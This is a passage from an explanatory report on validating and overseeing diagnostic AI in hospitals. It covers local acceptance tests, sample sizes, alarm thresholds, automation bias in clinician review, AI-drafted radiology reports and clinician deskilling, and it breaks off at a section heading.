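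Some models do perform well at new sites. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found, in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, that Sepsis Watch, a model developed at Duke University, had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.96 at four community sites. A hospital cannot know beforehand whether the model it has bought will perform as well, and even Epic, the vendor in this case, now agrees that the hospital should check. A company spokesperson quoted by Vaidya, a health technology journalist, said that local validation and customisation are consistent with Epic's guidance to customers.

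### How many hospitals test their tools

Many hospitals do check the models they use. Of more than 2,400 US hospitals surveyed in 2023, 65% used AI or other predictive models. Among those users, 61% had evaluated accuracy on their own data and 44% had looked for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. About a quarter of all the hospitals surveyed were therefore using models without having tested their accuracy locally. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* misreports these results by applying the percentages to 2,425 hospitals "using predictive models", when that was the number surveyed and only about 1,580 of them used any.

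The figures for 2024 are higher. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government brief, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of these, 82% evaluated accuracy, 74% evaluated bias and 79% monitored the tools after launch, according to the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025). Most hospitals had evaluated at least some of their models, but fewer had evaluated most or all of them, so the share of models tested locally is probably below 82%.

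The survey also provides little information about the quality of the tests. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that hospitals reported what proportion of their models had been evaluated on local data. A hospital that looked at 30 charts could presumably give the same answer as one that had specialists re-read 7,000 films. Most of these models are built into electronic records, so radiology departments may do better or worse.

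Half of critical access hospitals (small facilities at least 35 miles from another hospital) used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 80% of other hospitals, Healthcare Dive reports. Larger hospitals, city hospitals and members of hospital systems were also more likely to evaluate the AI they used, according to *Predictive AI adoption climbs as hospitals tighten governance*. We would expect this pattern if the main obstacle is the cost of testing.

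### A local acceptance test, step by step

*Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*, sets out four phases for a radiology department to follow: validation on the institution's own past data, deployment (first as a limited trial, then in full), value assessment, and surveillance after launch. Value assessment runs through all the other phases and covers financial and other returns. The ACR parameter described earlier gives more detail on what the test should contain, and would allow a practice to run it either in a separate computing environment or after giving the tool to a few users. For software that flags pneumothorax, the separate environment should come first, because old films are easy to collect and an error on them harms nobody.

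The work starts with the pass criteria, which the ACR wants agreed before the evaluation because people who have spent months choosing a product will find it easy to justify accepting 84% when the target was 90%. The criteria also need to specify what is being counted, such as hospital stays or individual scores. At Michigan, 13% of the hospital stays flagged by Epic's second version involved sepsis, but only 2% of the individual high scores came within the four hours before its onset. Both figures are correct, so a vendor and a hospital could disagree about the results if each used a different one. Chest films raise a similar problem because an intensive care patient may have one every morning, and ten films of the same collapsed lung are not ten independent cases.

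Overall agreement between AI and radiologists is a poor criterion for approving a tool. *Construction and application of high‐quality development model for public hospitals* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually thorough test at a hospital in Quzhou, China. The hospital ran its AI tools on 10,000 past cases. Two radiologists independently determined the correct answer for each case, and a third settled disagreements. The hospital then required more than 90% agreement between the AI and radiologists in a three-month pilot before full use. Software that never raised a pneumothorax alarm would easily meet that requirement, just as it would easily meet one for overall accuracy. Separate criteria for sensitivity and specificity would rule out such software.

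The ACR asks for a test sample with films from a variety of manufacturers, models and protocols, and with a range of image quality, including low-dose images where the practice uses them. If the patients include children, the plan should state their age groups. IT staff can draw the films at random within each group, and a medical physicist knows which machines differ enough to matter. Radiologists should not pick the films from memory, because people remember striking cases, and the vendor should not pick them either.

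Specialists then establish the correct answers, using CT where it exists and without seeing the tool's outputs. Their time is best spent on this step. A data scientist can then compare the tool's outputs with those answers and show where the errors fall. Suppose the tool flags 125 of 139 films with a pneumothorax, a sensitivity of 90%. It flags 21 of the 30 films from one old portable machine (70%) and 104 of the 109 from the other machines (95%). The overall sensitivity meets the target, but the tool performs much worse on films from the portable machine, which is used for patients too ill to leave their beds.

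A radiologist has to look at the 14 misses and many of the false alarms to see what they have in common. Missing five faint lines that two colleagues also disagreed about is less serious than missing five large collapses that anyone would have seen. The software may have failed on the portable films because of blurring, which a physicist might fix, or because air collects in a different place when patients lie flat, which nobody at the hospital can fix.

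The governance group then decides whether to accept the tool, refuse it, ask for more cases, or accept it for only some films, for instance by excluding those from the old machine. The ACR expects the group to keep minutes of its decisions, any risks it has accepted and the conditions under which it would withdraw the tool. It also wants the test results used in training, so that radiologists know from the first day that a clear result on a film from the portable machine is less reliable.

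Passing the test shows that a tool works, but the hospital needs a comparison to find out whether it helps. At Quzhou, sensitivity for lung nodules rose from 78% to 95% after the AI arrived. But over the same three years the hospital also bought a CT and an MRI scanner, installed its first PET-CT and increased its imaging staff from 82 to 98, so we cannot tell how much the software contributed. Even the overall gain is unclear, since the abstract gives a 23.7% improvement in diagnostic accuracy, while the text gives a rise from 88.9% to 92.5%. A hospital could get a more convincing answer from a limited trial, turning the tool on in alternate weeks and comparing the time from X-ray to reading with and without it.

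### How many cases a test needs

The number of positive cases limits how much a hospital can learn about sensitivity. To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the number of positive cases is approximately:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, the hospital needs 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 139, films that show a pneumothorax. If it takes consecutive films and 2% of them show one, it will need 139/0.02 = 6,950 films to find that many.

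| Positive cases | Margin around 90% sensitivity | Consecutive films at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±11 points | 1,500 |
| 60 | ±8 points | 3,000 |
| 139 | ±5 points | 6,950 |
| 385 | ±3 points | 19,250 |

These numbers apply to each group the hospital wants to assess separately. In the example above, detecting 21 of 30 cases on the portable machine is compatible with a true sensitivity between about 51% and 85%. That result is enough to show that there is a problem, but not how large it is.

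A hospital needs even more cases if it wants to show that the tool's sensitivity exceeds a minimum, rather than only estimate it. Suppose it will accept the tool only if the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity lies above 85%. With 139 positive cases, a tool with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass only about half the time. To give that tool an 80% chance of passing, the hospital would need roughly 360 positive cases, or 18,000 consecutive films.

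Specificity is much easier to measure. The 6,811 films without a pneumothorax would give it to within about half a percentage point, far more precisely than anyone needs. A department would do better to collect 139 films with a pneumothorax from its records and add 300 without one than to have specialists re-read all 6,950. It would still know the specificity to within 2.5 points. At two minutes per film, two radiologists could each read all 439 films in about 29 hours between them, compared with 463 hours for the full series.

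This shortcut has two drawbacks. First, about 125 of 140 alarms in the smaller sample would be right, or 89%, but the figure on the wards, at 2% prevalence, is still 27%. The hospital has to calculate the ward figure from the formula given earlier. Second, a search of old reports will find only the cases that somebody reported. Checking a random sample of films that both the reader and the tool called clear is of limited help. If specialists re-read 500 of them and find nothing, the true rate of overlooked cases could still be as high as 0.6%. Across the 6,470 or so such films in the full series, that rate would mean 39 missed cases, which would lower the sensitivity from 90% to 70%. Patients who happened to have a CT soon after their X-ray are therefore more useful to the test than their number suggests.

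### What a small hospital can do

A hospital that takes 3,000 chest films a year would need more than two years to collect 139 positive cases. The shortage of cases also affects tests of sepsis models. At the two critical access hospitals in the Mass General Brigham trial, Dutta and colleagues counted between 19 and 102 cases of sepsis in five and a half months, depending on the definition.

Such a hospital can still run a useful test if it sets a more modest goal. For example, it could test the tool on its 30 most recent confirmed pneumothoraces and decide beforehand to reject the tool if it flags fewer than 24.

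| True sensitivity at this hospital | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 80% | 61% |
| 60% | 2% |

The test will almost always catch a tool whose performance has collapsed, perhaps because the hospital's files have an unusual format or its only scanner is very old. It will often miss a tool that is mediocre. That may be good enough for triage, where a radiologist still reads every film, but not if the hospital wants to leave some films unread.

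Hospitals have to pool their cases to detect smaller shortfalls. Five similar hospitals with 30 cases each have 150 together, and they can share one data scientist and a panel of radiologists. Pooling works best when the hospitals have the same version of the tool and similar scanners. Each hospital should still run its own 30 cases to check that its images reach the software intact. A small hospital can also use a sensitivity estimate from a published test at a similar hospital. The vendor may help with the technical work, but if it also chooses the cases and marks the answers, the test only repeats the developer's internal test at the hospital.

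A silent trial adds little work even at a small hospital, since the radiologists read the films anyway. In a month, the hospital will learn little about sensitivity, but it will learn how many alarms would have arrived each night and whether the results came back before the radiologist had read the film. The hospital should agree beforehand what to do if a hidden alarm turns out to be a pneumothorax that the report missed. The obvious plan is for someone to check disagreements between the alarms and the reports promptly, and to call the patient's doctor if a pneumothorax was missed.

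### The threshold is a value judgement

All these tests measure the tool at a particular threshold. A lower threshold finds more disease but causes more false alarms. Suppose the hospital could lower the threshold on the usual 10,000 films with 200 pneumothoraces, so that sensitivity rises from 90% to 96% and specificity falls from 95% to 85%.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
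| Found | 180 | 192 |
| Missed | 20 | 8 |
| False alarms | 490 | 1,470 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 27% | 12% |

The lower threshold finds 12 more cases and adds 980 false alarms, or about 82 for each case gained. If each false alarm takes two minutes of a radiologist's attention, finding the 12 cases takes about 33 extra hours. Statistical skill can't settle whether that time is well spent. It may be if the cases are large collapses that would otherwise wait overnight, but not if they are small ones that would heal by themselves.

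The price of an extra case also depends on prevalence:

extra false alarms per extra case = [(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] × (fall in specificity / rise in sensitivity)

The same change in threshold produces 15 false alarms for each additional case caught in a trauma unit where 10% of films show a pneumothorax, and 165 in a clinic where 1% do. Two hospitals that weigh missed cases and false alarms the same way can therefore reasonably want different thresholds.

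Some teams try to avoid this judgement by using a formula to choose the threshold. A popular one, Youden's index, picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This treats a one-point gain in sensitivity as worth a one-point loss in specificity. At 2% prevalence, that means accepting up to 49 false alarms for each extra case found, because there are 49 healthy films for each diseased one. In the example, the rule would reject the lower threshold because it adds 82 false alarms per extra case. A hospital might agree, but it should decide by thinking about pneumothorax. When Dutta and colleagues used a threshold of this kind for sepsis, the model caught 82% of cases, and clinicians would have had to evaluate about nine patients to find each one, a workload that only some wards could manage.

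The governance group should choose the threshold after hearing from radiologists, emergency doctors and, ideally, patients, who had representatives on the committee that ran the Quzhou project. The developer and the hospital's data scientist can supply the table above for several thresholds, but radiologists know better how bad a missed pneumothorax is, and only they can look at the 12 films between the two thresholds and say what sort of cases they are. Radiologists shouldn't decide alone, though, because they are most affected by false alarms, while emergency doctors and patients are most affected by misses, so each group is likely to favour a different setting. The governance group should record the risk it has accepted in its minutes, in terms such as "we expect to miss 20 cases in 10,000 films".

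Many cleared products come with a fixed threshold, which limits the hospital's choice. A hospital that changes the threshold without the developer's support may be using the tool outside its intended use, and can no longer rely on the tests behind the clearance. But a hospital choosing between two products is still partly choosing between their thresholds, so the numbers of missed cases and false alarms should be part of the purchasing decision. The hospital also still has to measure how a fixed threshold performs on local patients, because the same threshold can have different effects in different places.

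The hospital can also ask the developer for another setting. Some developers have a change control plan, under which the FDA authorises certain modifications in advance. The ACR recommends that practices keep a record of the plan's scope. If many customers ask for a more sensitive setting, the developer has a reason to seek clearance for one.

Even without the developer's help, the hospital controls which films go to the tool and what happens after an alarm. If it sends only films from the trauma unit, the share of correct alarms rises from 27% to 67% at the same threshold, but the tool no longer helps anywhere else. It can have alarms reorder the list silently instead of paging someone, so that each false alarm is much less disruptive. It can also suppress repeated alarms about the same patient. In a 2026 simulation by Wong and colleagues, silencing sepsis alerts for eight hours after each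 one greatly reduced their number, although most of the remaining alerts were still wrong. If the trade-off is still unacceptable after such changes, the governance group should reject the product, even if its AUC is high.

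## Reviewing individual outputs: when a specialist's approval is an effective check

A tool that passes its local test still makes mistakes, and after launch those mistakes involve patients who are waiting for treatment. The usual safeguard is to have a clinician approve each output before it is used. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this, according to a BMJ (2026) article, which argues that the practice shifts responsibility to doctors. How well it protects patients depends on what the clinician does before approving.

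### Review, signature, second reading and supervision

In output review, a specialist examines one AI output before it affects a patient. In the pneumothorax example, the radiologist opens the flagged film, follows the edge of the lung, and accepts or rejects the alarm.

A signature only records who takes responsibility for a report. A radiologist can sign without looking at the film, so a hospital where every report is signed may still be doing very little review.

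In an independent second reading, the second reader answers without knowing the first answer, which makes agreement between the two much more informative. A radiologist who has already seen an arrow pointing at the left lung cannot read the film independently, however conscientious they are.

Supervision, unlike the review of individual outputs, concerns the system as a whole, including its error rate over several months and whether to keep using it. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) policy on human oversight makes a similar distinction, separating a clinical loop from the loops for design, governance and learning. Reviewing outputs one by one is a poor way to supervise a tool. If the pneumothorax software's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss 20 more cases in 10,000 films, and a radiologist who reads a few dozen films a day would probably not notice.

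How long a review takes also depends on the output. An alarm usually comes with a location, so the radiologist can check it quickly. To confirm that a film is clear, the radiologist has to read all of it, which takes about as long as reading it without the software. A hospital that expects review to catch cases the software missed therefore can't expect the software to save much reading time.

### Four conditions

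Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue that meaningful oversight takes more than a clinician's involvement. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises their four proposed conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene.

A department can check each of these. Radiologists have the relevant knowledge if they know, for instance, that the tool misses more cases on films from the old portable machine. They have time if the schedule allows for the minutes review takes. They lack authority if they must justify rejecting an alarm to a manager but need not justify accepting one. They lack the ability to intervene if the software pages the ward before they have opened the film, because a doctor may already be preparing a chest drain. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance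 guide for healthcare facilities, likewise says that the staff who oversee a system need both the authority and the technical means to adapt it or switch it off.

The hospital controls most of this, so van de Sande and colleagues want it to design oversight into the workplace instead of relying on individual vigilance. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) points out, however, that regulators and hospitals can do some of the governance but leave much of it to the individual clinician.

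In a more pessimistic viewpoint in *The Lancet*, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to a cursory approval, which reassures people without protecting patients. They add that clinicians in many poorer countries have so many patients that requiring constant human review is unrealistic and may increase risk. In *Who's really in the loop?*, Pakenham-Walsh (2026) reproduces the viewpoint's summary and several extracts.

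The viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues is an argument and does not measure how many reviews are symbolic. But its claim that a single reviewer will not detect some harms to particular groups fits the cost-based risk score described earlier, where giving a reviewer more time would not have helped.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

Reviewers also make mistakes, including rejecting outputs that were right. Suppose the AI errs at rate e, and the specialist catches a share c of its errors and wrongly overturns a share o of its correct outputs. Then:

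remaining error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

If an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and a specialist catches 60% of the errors, 20 errors remain. If the specialist also overturns 2% of the 950 correct outputs, that adds 19 errors, for a total of 39, so the review still helps. If the specialist overturns 4%, that adds 38, for a total of 58, which is more than the AI made alone.

Review reduces the number of errors only if o is below ec/(1 − e). With c at 60%, the limits are:

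| AI's error rate | Highest share of correct outputs the specialist can overturn |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.6% |

As the AI improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs that they could wrongly change. A radiologist whose review improved the results of a mediocre tool may, with the same skill, worsen the results of a very good one.

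The formula can mislead because it counts all errors equally. In 10,000 films, the pneumothorax software misses 20 cases and raises 490 false alarms, for a total of 510 errors. Suppose a radiologist reviews only the alarms, rejects 90% of the false ones, and wrongly rejects 5% of the 180 correct ones. Total errors fall from 510 to 78, but missed cases rise from 20 to 29. Reviewing only the alarms cannot reduce missed cases, so the hospital should count the two kinds of error separately, as in the acceptance test.

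Another difficulty is that c and o tend to rise and fall together. A radiologist who trusts the software spoils few correct outputs but also catches few errors, while one who distrusts it catches more errors but spoils more correct outputs. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical therefore won't always help. They need to be more sceptical of incorrect outputs than of correct ones, and experiments can measure how well they do this.

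### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own judgement would have been better. The best-known experiment on it in radiology is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared these, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

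The formula, applied to these results with an error rate of 30% (12 out of 40), shows roughly what the radiologists' review would have been worth.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

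Only the very experienced readers would have been more accurate than the suggestions, and only by about one percentage point. Even they were wrong in more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion, whether or not they followed it. However, the study counts a one-step difference on the BI-RADS scale as an error, and readers often differ by that much. Wrong suggestions were also far more common than a hospital would tolerate, and they came just after the researchers had built up the readers' trust. The experiment shows that even experts can be misled, but its percentages do not apply to clinical practice.

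*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* has a cleaner comparison because nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. The numbers are small, but the unaided readings help separate the AI's effect from mistakes readers would have made anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, counts any answer that matches a wrong suggestion as automation bias, which would include those mistakes.

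Giving the reviewing to senior staff may not make it more effective. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) reports on 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest films from 324 patients, with and without an AI's estimates. Neither years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging nor familiarity with AI tools predicted who would benefit from the AI. Radiologists who performed poorly without it did not reliably gain more from it either.

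The size of the AI's mistake did matter. When its estimate was within 20 points of the correct probability, the radiologists' own estimates improved by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, theirs got worse by about 17. Only 371 assessments involved mistakes that large, compared with more than 176,000 where the AI was within 20 points.

These results are compatible with the smaller studies, because experience may help a reader resist a deliberately introduced error without predicting who benefits from a tool that is mostly right. It is safer for a department to do as Yu and colleagues suggest and measure how each radiologist responds to the AI on a realistic set of cases before deciding who should use it.

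To find c, one has to divide by the number of AI errors, not by all observations. Dividing by all observations can make the problem look negligible when the tool is good. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI assistance for pathologists, the specialists who examine tissue under a microscope. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 observations, or 0.6% of the total, and improvements were more common, so the pathologists did better overall. But in most of those observations the AI was presumably right, so nobody could have followed it into a mistake.

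### Why good advice is often wasted

A reviewer can also make mistakes by failing to use correct advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists through teleradiology companies to read chest X-rays with or without an AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Yu and colleagues appear to have used part of the same data, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

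The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five senior specialists. Access to the clinical history improved the radiologists' average performance, but access to the AI's predictions did not, even though their estimates moved towards those predictions. They did better when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, which alone would only have reduced the benefit. They also treated the prediction and their own impression as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same film.

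The pneumothorax example shows how much harm the second mistake can do. An alarm from the software raises the probability of a pneumothorax from 2% to 27%, because alarms are 18 times as common on films with one (90% compared with 5%). Suppose a radiologist's own impression of a faint line is equally informative. If the two were independent, the probability after both would be:

odds = (2/98) × 18 × 18 = 6.6, or a probability of 87%

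But if both are reacting to the same skin fold, the alarm adds almost no information, and the correct probability is still close to 27%. A radiologist who multiplies the evidence in this way will be very confident in the finding even though the patient's lung is probably normal.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these mistakes, most cases would be better decided by either the radiologist alone or the AI alone than by the two together. Screening trials have tested a related idea. They also find that many more cases would suit a radiologist with AI if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, so training might change the conclusion. The participants had no chance to learn from months of feedback on the same tool.

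### Advice from language models

A language model gives a diagnosis in fluent prose, often with reasons and references, so a doctor has more to check than a coloured box on a film. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions with and without a model's advice. The advice raised their accuracy from 71% to 83% on average.

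The physicians also judged whether the model's cited sources supported its answer. When they thought at least one did, they adopted correct advice that differed from their own answer 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise. But they also resisted incorrect advice less often, 35% of the time rather than 92%. A citation that looks supportive seems to make physicians more willing to follow the model, whether or not it is right. However, the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, and a physician who already believes an answer may be more inclined to see support for it.

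Wrong advice can leave clinicians worse off than no advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that this happened in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. It also reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. Having enough time to check the output therefore matters more for a long AI-written assessment than for a single alarm.

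Most of this evidence comes from written cases, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that the same is true of randomised studies of language models in general. A doctor reviewing a written case can't examine the patient or ask a colleague, but also has no other patients waiting.

One trial in practice found less cause for concern. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by physicians who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the physicians were not copying the chatbot's text. This result does not show how many of the chatbot's errors they noticed, and they may also have made little use of the parts that were correct.

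A reviewer can even do more harm than good. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI alone can outperform people who use the same AI. Supporters of removing review could cite this, though such tasks cover only part of a doctor's work.

### What happened over five years in one hospital system

Laboratory experiments last hours, which is too short to show how a reviewer's habits may change over years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists across 117,063 scans as a large US academic health system introduced software that flags pulmonary embolism on CT.

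In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the emboli that the software flagged. In the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. They might have learned from experience that the flags were usually right, or they might have stopped checking them properly. Either could explain the fall, and only an independent assessment could show which did. For example, a panel could re-read the disputed scans without knowing which finding was the software's and which was the radiologist's.

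When the software found no embolism, the radiologists agreed 97% of the time. This is weak evidence of careful review because most such scans show no embolism.

Follow-up scans don't help much either. Some patients whose radiologist had diagnosed an embolism, although the software found none, had another scan within 30 days. In 54% of those repeat scans, neither the radiologist nor the software found an embolism. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Death rates stayed roughly the same after the software was introduced, which makes large harms less likely but doesn't rule out small ones.

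Under one hospital system's policy that a radiologist review every output, some radiologists rejected half of the flagged emboli even after years of using the software, while others accepted nearly all of them. Managers cannot easily identify the careful reviewers from the logs. Radiologists who hovered over about 26% of the alerts agreed with 91% of the flagged emboli, while those who hovered over 8% and those who hovered over 45% both agreed with 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group was bypassing the software and the 45% group was scrutinising it.

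### Reports that the AI drafts

Newer products draft a whole report, which the radiologist edits and signs. This makes review harder because a draft contains many statements, and some of its errors are omissions. A radiologist can check the sentence "small left pneumothorax" against the film. But if the draft never mentions a pneumothorax, nothing in the text prompts the radiologist to look for one, so catching the omission requires examining the film as if there were no draft.

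The largest figures come from Mosaic Clinical Technologies, a subsidiary of the US radiology group Radiology Partners that has a product to sell. It analysed 237,905 past examinations that radiologists had read without AI. Panels of radiologists then judged a sample of findings without knowing whether each came from the AI or the original report. The company reports that 91.2% of the AI's chest X-ray drafts were free of errors, compared with 83.0% of the original reports, and that the AI would have added 46.5% more confirmed cases of pneumothorax.

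These company figures compare an unedited draft with a report by a radiologist working alone, but patients get a draft that a radiologist has edited. Judging the edited reports requires knowing how many errors editors catch and how many they add. If the 8.8% error rate is accurate, an editor who caught 60% of the errors would improve the reports only if they introduced errors into fewer than about 6% of the correct drafts. Radiologists might well manage this, since leaving a correct sentence alone is easier than writing one, but the published figures do not show that they do.

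Mosaic reports that radiologists became 27% more efficient on CT and 31% on X-rays, compared with their own earlier performance. They could be spending less time typing or less time looking at the images. The company says it monitors how often radiologists change the drafts and how long they take to sign, to detect over-reliance. Both measures are useful warnings, but as with pulmonary embolism, a fall in edits could mean that the drafts had improved or that radiologists had stopped checking them. By 22 October 2026 the models had drafted nearly eight million examinations under a research protocol, so the company has enough cases to find out which by having specialists re-read a random sample of signed reports.

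### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest proposal is for specialists to record their own answers before seeing the AI's. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies that used this order. The main advantage of recording answers first is that the hospital can measure how often specialists switch from a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, after seeing the AI's.

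The evidence that reading before seeing the AI's answer improves decisions is weaker. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the order of aided and unaided readings affected diagnostic quality. Specialists who have committed to an answer can still defer to the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed their first reading. Some had noticed a finding the AI pointed out, which is how review should work, but others simply trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust was the main reason. Reading first also requires a full reading each time, so a hospital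 would adopt it for the independence and practice it gives specialists, not for speed.

Showing reviewers the AI's uncertainty, so that they can concentrate on doubtful outputs, may not make their checks more effective. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues saw the AI's probabilities, and its uncertain predictions were the ones that made them perform worse. A probability is evidently not enough if people combine it badly with their own impression. Decentrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* lists a trial at Lahore University of Management Sciences of a more explicit warning, in which physicians see the model's usual accuracy and a colour that indicates confidence in the particular case. For radiology, the results so far favour hiding the AI's prediction when it is uncertain, though a hospital would need to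 test that too.

Explanations have been studied the most, with mixed results. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The study randomised 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases with no help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without help. Neither a diagnosis alone nor a ranked list of five possibilities made a clear difference.

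Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the model's diagnosis 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 31% of the time with the bare diagnosis. With the ranked list, they gave its first entry 80% of the time. The step-by-step version was also right more often, in 80% of cases compared with 75% for the bare diagnosis. When the analysis included only cases on which all three versions were equally right or wrong, the advantage of the reasoning was no longer significant. The results show that a poor format can make review worse, but not that a good one makes reviewers better at catching errors.

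The hospital can also occasionally plant an output that it knows to be wrong, check whether the reviewer rejects it, and correct it before it can affect anyone. Airport security does the same with images of fictitious weapons. Planting errors is the most direct way to measure c, because the hospital knows how many there are. By the sample-size formula from the previous section, estimating a c of 60% to within 10 points takes about 92 planted errors, or roughly nine for each radiologist in a department of ten. That is enough to estimate c for the department but not for any one radiologist. The hospital should plant correct outputs too, or reviewers could pass by rejecting everything. None of the experiments described here tested whether knowing about planted cases makes reviewers more careful with real ones.

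They did not test protected time either, although it is one of the four conditions, so the argument for it is mostly arithmetic. At two minutes each, reviewing 670 alarms takes about 22 hours. If a department adds the alarms without freeing those hours, some reviews will be superficial. But the radiologists who followed wrong advice in the experiments showed no sign of being short of time, so extra time alone is unlikely to be enough. Training has similar limits. The radiologists studied by Yu and colleagues had been trained on the AI and had seen examples of its predictions, but its large errors still misled them.

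### Staying able to do the task

A reviewer must be able to do the task without the AI, and people get worse at tasks they stop practising. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021.

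The comparison covered only examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. If the fall was real and due to the AI, they missed adenomas that they would have found a few months earlier.

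The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, replied that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 when those with AI are included, and that tired doctors might find fewer adenomas. Even with the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before the AI arrived. Either the loss of skill was larger than the help the software gave, or the later patients or working conditions were different. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, though they may have lost a habit of searching, which can happen faster. A randomised study that took the AI away from some doctors after a year and followed them for longer could distinguish these possibilities.

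Even if the Polish result has another cause, the risk of losing skill depends on how the hospital uses the tool. Radiologists who use pneumothorax software for triage still read all 10,000 films, so they get as much practice as before. If they reviewed only the alarms, they would read 670 films, all already marked, and would no longer practise searching an unmarked film. The problem is worse for trainees, who may never acquire that skill if they have always worked with marked films.

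A department can protect its radiologists' unaided skill by having each of them read some films with the software switched off. If specialists re-read a sample of those films, the department will also learn whether unaided performance is falling. Trainees need to read a larger share of films this way, and they should show that they can find a pneumothorax unaided before anyone counts their approval as a check on the software.

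## Dividing cases between the AI and the specialist

When specialists review every output, an easy case gets as many readers as a hard one. A hospital could instead give more readers to the cases that seem to need them. One reason to try this comes from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, who calculated that either the radiologist or the AI alone would decide most cases better than the two together. The best evidence comes from breast screening. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), so they can drop one and still have a radiologist look at every woman's images.

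### Case division, assistance and triage

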